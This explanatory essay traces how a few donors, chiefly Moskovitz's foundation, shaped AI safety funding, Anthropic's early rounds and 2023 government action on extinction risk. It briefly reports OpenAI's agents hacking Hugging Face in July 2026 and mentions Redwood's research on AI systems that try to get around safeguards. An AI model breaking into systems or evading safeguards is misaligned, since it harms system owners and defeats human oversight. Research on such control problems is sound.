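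One participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* says Altman offered the seat quite casually, as an invitation and not in exchange for the grant. If that is right, the friendships may have mattered more than the $30 million. Another commenter warns that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. The foundation had planned to consider that question after three years, when it would decide whether to renew the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found a competitor.

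### Anthropic's first investors

The Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees started a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. Tallinn led its first round of outside investment, which raised $124 million. Anthropic said the other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million second round in 2022. Anthropic listed his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the other investors, and Tallinn, McClave and the Swiss nonprofit invested again.

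*Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were also three of effective altruism's largest donors. They were therefore paying for independent research on dangerous AI and also buying shares in a company that built it.

Ordinary investors were not interested in Anthropic at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that more than 20 venture capital firms turned the company down and that many dismissed it as a science project. The number comes from Anjney Midha, an early investor, and the title of 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) puts it at 21 of 22. Midha has a reason to favor this account, since it makes him one of the few investors who saw the opportunity. But the list of early backers is consistent with it,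 and no venture firm led a round until Spark Capital did in 2023.

The case for influence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, where several other donors could have replaced any one of them, because the investors outside the circle had considered Anthropic and refused. Without the circle's money, Schmidt might have put in more, and a team that had helped build OpenAI's best models would probably have found another investor eventually. But Anthropic would have been smaller for a year or two, when training a competitive model was becoming expensive. It has since raised more than $130 billion from about 300 investors.

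The ties between the donors and the company continued after the early funding rounds. By 2026 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, where he led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models. The Swiss nonprofit is now called Macroscopic and plans to give away $100 million in 2026. Zach Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has served on the trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over Anthropic.

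FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had given around $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August, and some recipients of later grants had to return the money. Moskovitz wrote afterwards that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening". FTX's failure left him as the main donor again.

### Calls for proposals, hiring and guesswork

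A foundation that provides most of the grants in a field can influence what researchers study without directing them, by publishing a list of the work it wants to fund. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving put out a call for proposals in technical safety research that described the directions it thought most important, so researchers choosing projects that year could see what the field's largest donor would fund. Its grants for such work rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 projects, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Both the call and a simpler approval process contributed to the increase.

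Staff have since begun looking for people to start the organisations they think are missing. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* mentions several gaps, including better model specifications (documents describing how an AI system should behave) and software to protect AI companies from theft. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the foundation closed one of its calls for proposals to free up staff for this kind of recruiting. The foundation's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, which is more than four times what Tallinn's fund gave in all of 2025.

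In the letter, Berger warns staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" and asks them to stay open to people who know their own subject better. This is sensible, but the pressure to move quickly makes it harder to do. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The foundation approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Faster approval can spare researchers months of waiting, but having fewer approvers also leaves fewer people to notice a bad idea or a conflict of interest.

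The donor's influence on hiring is slower and probably larger. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS began with a group of five fellows and now runs several groups a year of about 100 people. It accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants and reports that more than 80 per cent of alumni work full-time in AI safety, some at the largest AI companies and in government. Good Ventures also supports the Horizon fellowships, which place people in Congress. The low acceptance rate suggests that many people already wanted to do this work, and that funding determined how many could do it for a living.

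Redwood Research is an example of how a grant can spread a research agenda. With the foundation's support, Redwood developed methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they try to get around the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now works on the same problem. When OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger isn't a neutral judge of that, but few other donors were funding such research when Redwood started, and nobody was selling it.

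Applicants also guess what a donor will like, which leaves little trace because the proposals they never write don't appear in lists of rejections. Some evidence comes from a public exchange under *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, told Moskovitz that people around the foundation had become afraid to speak or to try unusual projects. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's reading and accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not wanted this effect and would try to reduce it.

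In *lukeprog’s Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the foundation's work on AI policy, listed staff and grantees who had publicly criticised the leading AI companies. The list is some evidence against the suspicion that the foundation protects those companies, but it does not address Habryka's other worry, that someone could lose a grant for criticising Moskovitz.

### Work that lost its funding

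The same 2024 announcement is the clearest example of areas losing funding because the main donor changed his mind. Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving. It did not publish a full list, but people who knew the grantees said the areas included the welfare of insects and wild animals, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Organisations close to the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, also lost support.

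Moskovitz gave several reasons and objected when people treated them as only a matter of public relations. He said he had limited time and attention, disliked having to answer for grants he did not believe in, and thought that research on digital minds encouraged people to imagine that AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios". Habryka replied that AI risk is too complicated for a donor to decide in advance which conclusions people may reach, and called the policy a blacklist. Moskovitz conceded that he had applied the policy broadly because he could not know every grantee.

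The aftermath was close to an experiment, because one donor had left and the research had not changed. A contributor from the research group Rethink Priorities wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding* that the group had probably lost significant money for work on digital minds and had found no long-term replacement, but admitted that this was partly speculation. Todd, who helped assess applications for Tallinn's fund that year, guessed that groups in the abandoned categories could now reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. In that funding round, they had to look 1.5 to 3 times as good as before to get a grant. Other donors replaced only some of the lost money. Tallinn's fund gave out more than $19 million, although it had planned on $5 million to $15 million, and gaps remained.

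In October 2025 Good Ventures agreed to consider digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre policy work. It had been wary of some conservative groups. Muehlhauser had argued that this hardly mattered, because the foundation could find other donors for them and what it lacked was good proposals. Habryka thought the wariness itself discouraged people from starting such groups. They could both be right, because if potential founders expect a refusal, they will do something else, and the foundation will see a shortage of applicants. This resembles what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, though nobody needed to intend it.

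Another refusal is harder to interpret. Habryka had asked the foundation for money to develop Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to bring in donors besides Moskovitz and Tallinn. It declined, and Habryka said its staff had discouraged the work for years. Another participant replied that Tallinn was the natural backer, since money from Open Philanthropy would hardly have made the field more independent of it. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". In 2026 he was among the first backers of Habryka's next attempt, Lightcone Commons.

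Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of not funding it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic makes it fair to ask whether she is right. But a donor who thought protest campaigns do not work would also decline to fund the group, so the decision alone does not show Coefficient's motive.

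### Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI shares

Moskovitz may not remain the dominant donor for long. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) values these pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated fortune. That figure is based on Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion and a Forbes estimate that each founder owns about 1.8 per cent of the company. If Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation that some people expected at its initial public offering, and the founders kept the same stakes, the pledges would be worth about $200 billion.

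Anthropic's employees also have money to give. In February 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Nearly 30 of its employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The money may never be donated, since people can break pledges and share prices can fall.

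The other new donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that came out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 with a 26 per cent stake in the business, worth about $130 billion. Most of that is shares, not cash. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the head of another foundation called an early $40.5 million round of grants "embarrassingly small". The bulletin estimates the foundation's AI safety giving at nothing in 2025 and $250 million in 2026. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the programme responsible for this giving.

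Organisations that evaluate AI models risk becoming dependent on money from the companies whose models they evaluate. Anthropic's new policy recommends outside review and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky noted on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the same reviewers, so a reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares might still depend on people who do.

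The evaluators' funding rules vary. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large laboratories. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from laboratory employees. Transformer has a similar difficulty because its main funder, as it disclosed, is Coefficient Giving.

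In 2026 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of these donors and grantees argue in public, turned the worry into predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will provide a dominant share of funding for AI safety nonprofits, which the critic put at more than 40 per cent.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
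- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

The critic would admit to being wrong if more than half the funding came from outside the industry and the organisations' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The critic states what would count against the theory, as Dahl wanted, and this is unusual and welcome. The first prediction could easily come true. If the founders gave away a tenth of $37.8 billion each year and a third of that went to AI safety, they would provide about 41 per cent of the field's money, assuming that other donors stayed at their expected 2026 level. That would show that the field depended on Anthropic's wealth, but not that the wealth had changed anyone's findings. The third prediction is flawed because METR refuses much of the money in question and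 could grow slowly for that reason alone. The second is the best test, though donors may sincerely doubt that binding limits would work. An evaluator that softened or buried a result after taking the money would be more convincing evidence.

### The case for a second large funder

Suppose the new money could either double the size of Coefficient Giving or create a second foundation just as large. With two foundations, a researcher whose proposal one undervalued could apply to the other, and the field would lose less if one of them failed as FTX did. But with more independent donors, a harmful project is more likely to be funded, because only the most enthusiastic donor has to approve it. Experienced grantmakers are also scarce, so a new foundation might hire them from Coefficient Giving and end up with the same opinions.

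The OpenAI Foundation has already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease. It has also announced that Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy in 2017, is joining its board, and described him as an independent voice on the industry's safeguards. His public warnings about AI support that description. Even so, the foundation, the second large donor, is drawing on people who advised the first.

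Coefficient agrees that the concentration is a problem. In 2025 it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, while a smaller fund was already paying for some of that research. Many of its grantees want no single donor to provide most of their budget, and Coefficient has sometimes matched other people's gifts to help them achieve this. It also told prospective donors that it could usually point them to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures was not well placed to make some of them.

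Asked whether Coefficient was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger told Smith that it was "definitely not", and that he did not think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient's ties to Anthropic are closer than that answer suggests, since its main donor was an early investor and its co-founder works there and is married to the company's president. Coefficient does disclose some ties that outsiders might miss. In a footnote to his annual letter, Berger mentions that his wife had joined MATS, a Coefficient grantee, as a research manager.

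In 2025 Coefficient directed just over $1 billion across all its causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its team for working with such donors grew from two people to ten. Money from these donors makes Coefficient less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but it may do little for a researcher Coefficient has turned down. If Anthropic's employees give through Coefficient or follow its recommendations, the field will have many more donors, but much the same people will choose what to fund.

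## How extinction risk reached government agendas in 2023

Thousands of scientists signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2015, but governments took little notice. In 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*, the question of whether AI endangers human existence reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, so officials had their own reasons to consider AI. But many of the people who told them how to think about it had known one another for years, and several relied on the same few donors.

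### The pause letter

In an open letter on 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if a pause could not start quickly. The letter lists 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the heads of several nonprofits and two professors, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

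The Future of Life Institute's largest donor by far was Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. The institute's *Finances* states that Tallinn, a board member since the founding, is the only donor with a role in its decisions. The letter was still easy to see as Musk's campaign because he had paid for the institute's first research grants. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* at first called his foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor.

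The institute was living on a gift it had already received and had little reason to fear an unhappy donor, so its funding is poor evidence that Musk controlled the letter. But he did have an interest in the outcome, because he had incorporated xAI earlier that month and a pause at the leading laboratories would have helped a newcomer. The institute argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

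The letter warned about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, and it called for new regulators, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm. Critics still thought it focused on the wrong problems. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote that the letter fuelled hype and made existing harms harder to address, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*. Some of the researchers the letter cited also objected. The institute replied that existing harms and future risks were not mutually exclusive.

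No leading laboratory paused, and few of the laboratories' employees signed the letter. Its clearest effect on an official body was on UNESCO, which, by the institute's account, used the attention to press its member states to act on its ethics principles. Those principles are mainly about rights and fairness rather than extinction.

### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, first proposed the statement, according to CNN (2023). More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

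Moskovitz's foundation was one of the centre's large funders. It gave $5.16 million in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*), $1.43 million in February 2023 (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*) and $4.03 million in April (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*), a total of $10.6 million in the seven months before the statement. Most of this was general support, so it helped pay for whatever the centre chose to do, but it does not show that the foundation asked for the statement. In October 2023, five months after the statement, the foundation made a final grant of $1.87 million to cover about a year's operations (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*). It probably would not have ended its funding so soon after the statement's success if it had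 seen the centre as a way to promote its own views.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, describes how the statement spread. The organisers first showed it to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. It then reached the laboratories, where employees added their names. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people who had voiced their worries only in private. If he is right, the organisers mainly gave people who already agreed a way to say so together, and changed few minds.

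The laboratory heads also had access to government before the statement appeared. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May, and Altman had already told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. But the statement itself reached the European Parliament in September, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address.

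The three executives had not signed the pause letter. The pause it demanded would have cost them money, while the statement called for no specific action. Hendrycks said he had avoided a menu of 30 possible interventions because it would dilute the message. That was a sensible way to get signatures, but it left whoever reached officials next to propose the remedies.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

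In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies, which a 1970 law allows. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, and Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon.

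Politico's evidence that the fellows and their backers had access was strong:

- Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Others were at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.
- A fellow who had come straight from OpenAI worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers.
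- Open Philanthropy had given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, became a trustee of Anthropic in September. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million from the foundation since 2019.
- In April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

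Critics told Politico that this network was drawing attention away from other risks. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and that a licensing regime would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly, so advocates may get only one chance.

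Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs and did not send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity. A programme with that reputation will attract like-minded applicants even without screening.

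Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, while Raji's side thought the opposite. Both effects are possible, because a licence for the largest models would not affect a start-up with a modest product but would hinder one that wanted to become the next Anthropic.

Licensing is the clearest test of whether the network changed policy. It reached the agenda that September, when Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley included it in their legislative framework. The network may have helped, but Blumenthal's spokesman would not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Altman had also publicly recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May, which was probably enough by itself to put it on the agenda. People with ties to Open Philanthropy also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed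 it in June because it looked like "picking winners".

### The Senate forums

If Horizon fellows could set an agenda, their influence should have been visible in the nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" that Schumer held between September and December. Three of the four senators who hosted the forums employed fellows, although Young's office said its fellow mostly worked on biotechnology. Politico spotted at least two fellows in photographs of the first forum.

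The programme was quite different from what the critics had feared. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists forums on innovation, jobs, high-impact uses such as hiring and lending, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. The eighth forum, on the last day, covered "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened it by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their probability of doom. The guests included Bengio, Russell, the head of MIRI (the charity that had once helped Hassabis meet Thiel), Anthropic and OpenAI staff, and investors who thought the danger imaginary. Russell noticed that those who answered zero were almost exactly the guests with money at stake.

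Max Tegmark, the institute's president, attended the second forum and made nearly the opposite complaint to Raji's, that there was "a great unwillingness to discuss large-scale risks". He said in FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023) that he was the only guest who raised them, and that another speaker said outright that they should not talk about such things.

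The circle around Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had more success that day. Schumer came out and told reporters that the government should spend at least $32 billion on AI. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. Its former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, was in the room and now ran a think tank that Schmidt had founded. In May 2024 the four hosts, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap whose first recommendation was to reach $32 billion a year for non-defence AI. The roadmap mentioned doomsday scenarios in its introduction and made proposals on jobs, bias and deepfakes.

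*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found that reactions outside the industry were mostly negative. In Tech Policy Press' *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blamed the "really dominant presence" of companies at the forums. Around 60 per cent of the guests at the first and most visible forum came from large technology companies. If civil rights were crowded out in the Senate, commercial interests are a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

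### Hogarth's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Britain moved much further in the same months. In March 2023 its government published a "pro-innovation" policy paper on AI that mentioned existential risk only in passing. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, partly to build national capability. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

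In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, and in April he had published a Financial Times essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce concentrated on safety. Its advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, the former adviser to Open Philanthropy, and the Center for AI Safety was among its partners. Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism now largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The appointments make that plausible for the taskforce. But Sunak picked Hogarth after the essay and the summit announcement, so the prime minister was already interested.

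The government organised and paid for the summit, which took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Sunak's representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the diplomat Jonathan Black, prepared it. The guests included Harris, a Chinese vice-minister, Musk and the heads of the main laboratories. Three of the four round tables on risks dealt with catastrophic misuse, sudden advances or loss of control, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or job losses, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. This argument has some merit, since a runaway system would affect every country. But the summit's focus also meant that people who studied present harms had a much smaller place at the most prominent AI meeting of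 the year.

London and Washington are useful to compare because ChatGPT and Hinton's warnings reached both at the same time. Washington had far more fellows and think tanks funded by the foundation, yet only one of its nine forums was about extinction risk, while the subject took up most of a summit in London. The number of ties therefore predicts the outcome poorly, and a few well-placed people probably mattered more than a large network. London had a prime minister who could act without the legislature and wanted an international role for his country, and a chairman who already shared the concern.

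### Testing the distraction argument

Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is an empirical question, but in 2023 people on both sides usually asserted an answer without evidence. Biden's executive order of 30 October is evidence that it does not. The order required reports on the most powerful models, but it also covered fraud, discrimination, privacy and displaced workers, and Joy Buolamwini, a leading critic of biased AI, called it comprehensive. Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

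Later policy texts also continued to address present harms. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which words occur near one another in official documents from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the best-connected terms were "risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system". In the European texts, "high risk" came first, followed by "AI system" and two terms for rights. The method is crude, since "risk" can mean anything from a biased loan decision to human extinction.

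The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

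| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In every other row, reading about extinction left people as worried about present harms as before, or slightly more so.

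The experiments are good evidence about the public, but Venkatasubramanian's argument was about Congress. A committee's time is limited, so an afternoon spent on one issue is unavailable for another, even though a person can worry about both. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of a year of news coverage. The experiments refute the distraction argument as applied to the public, but they don't test whether it holds for institutions. The evidence on institutions, such as the Senate programme and the Bletchley round tables, points in opposite directions.

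When he took up extinction risk, Sunak was probably responding more to scientists and executives than to voters. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, while lost jobs and damaged relationships raised concern. Some of them work for campaign groups that want to know what mobilises people, so they have a reason to get this right. The Center for AI Safety had cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but people can hold that view without demanding action.

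### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used academic co-authorship to look for a divide between AI safety and ethics researchers. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they picked out 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keywords and then a language model. They classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in the author's papers, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

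They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. The share is 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers alone. The total can be higher than both parts if the figures count only ties between authors who worked on just one of the two subjects. For every 100 ties between two safety authors, there would then be about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between a safety author and an ethics author, so 177 of 213 ties, or 83.1 per cent, would stay within one subject. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 per cent, worked on both subjects, so the 83.1 per cent figure seems to leave out half the field and describe only how specialists choose partners.

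Roytburg and Miller also find that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. They conclude that exchange between the two fields depends on a handful of brokers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the paths. Most of the concentration would appear between any two groups of authors in this network, because a few very prolific people connect everybody.

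The clearest sign of separation is that 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. This is weaker evidence of separation than it appears, because only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers can reach each other within five steps.

Co-authorship shows who works together. It can reveal that two groups seldom test each other's assumptions, and that an official who consults one may not hear from the other. It cannot show who advised a minister or set a summit's programme, and most of these authors did neither. The labels also fit the 2023 dispute poorly, because "safety" here includes technical work on robustness and explaining a model's output that has little to do with extinction. Roytburg and Miller argue that policy documents reproduce the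 divide, and criticise the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led after Bletchley, for largely neglecting bias and fairness. The report has sections on bias, jobs, privacy and copyright, so it is a weak example of this.

Guest lists are better evidence about agendas. Narayanan and several other specialists in present harms spoke at the Senate's fourth forum, and Russell and Bengio, who had warned of extinction risk, spoke at its eighth. Senators heard from both camps, but mostly at separate forums.

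### ChatGPT and the senior scientists

A simpler explanation for 2023 is that the technology suddenly improved and eminent scientists became alarmed. The timing strongly supports it. Open Philanthropy had been funding this work since 2015 and had given Georgetown's centre $55 million before its launch in 2019. Those ties existed for years before any government held a summit on extinction, and the first summit came within a year of ChatGPT's release.

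The scientists also had standing that donors could not have given them. Hinton had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and nothing suggests that a grant changed Hinton's mind. Surveys reviewed in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* also consistently found more public concern about AI than excitement.

Governments took up AI because of ChatGPT, but that doesn't explain why so many of them discussed extinction. ChatGPT could have led instead to a year of argument about copyright or jobs, as it did in much of the Senate. Hinton's and Bengio's opinions became an official talking point partly because funded organisations had a text ready, collected the signatures and knew whom to call. Without these organisations' donors, governments would almost certainly still have turned to AI in 2023, and some would have heard Hinton's warning, but they seem much less likely to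 have held a summit devoted largely to catastrophic risk, with a government team already testing for it.

### What governments adopted and what they reversed

Several policies followed within months, and most asked for information or promises instead of limiting what companies could build.

| Measure | 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety commitments to the White House | 15 companies, July and September | Never binding |
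| Licensing of advanced AI | In the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September | Congress did not pass it |
| Biden's executive order, with reports on the most powerful models | 30 October | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, on risks up to catastrophic harm | 28 countries and the EU, November | The US and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025 |
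| British AI Safety Institute, successor to Hogarth's taskforce | November | Renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | November | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |

The two institutes outlasted the executive order, although both governments dropped "safety" from the names. Britain's institute had its own budget, had hired researchers from the laboratories and did technical work that ministers of either party could use, while the order depended on the president's support. Neither country adopted the proposed pause, which would have hurt the laboratories most.

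## The OpenAI board dispute of November 2023

Sam Altman attended the Bletchley summit at the start of November 2023 as head of OpenAI, the best-known AI company in the world. About two weeks later, OpenAI's board dismissed him. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board. Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to remove him, so the case is a good test of how well formal authority holds up against connections.

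### What the board controlled

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both. Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe the board's unusual powers in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. The directors had to put OpenAI's mission of building safe AGI that benefits humanity ahead of investors' profits. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The board would also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, at which point Microsoft would lose its rights to newer technology. Microsoft was by far the largest investor but had no board seat or vote.

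Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman left in March because his investments in other AI companies could conflict with the role. Shivon Zilis, an executive close to Elon Musk and the mother of four of his children, also left that year, as did Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. These departures left six directors, so the four who wanted Altman out had a majority without the fifth vote they would have needed on a board of nine.

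Three of the six, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had founded OpenAI together and still worked there. The others were independent directors, who held no shares in the company:

- Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer. Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, arguably competed with ChatGPT, though D'Angelo has described the two as closer to collaborators.
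- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in 2018.
- Helen Toner, who joined in 2021, worked at the Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy had funded heavily.

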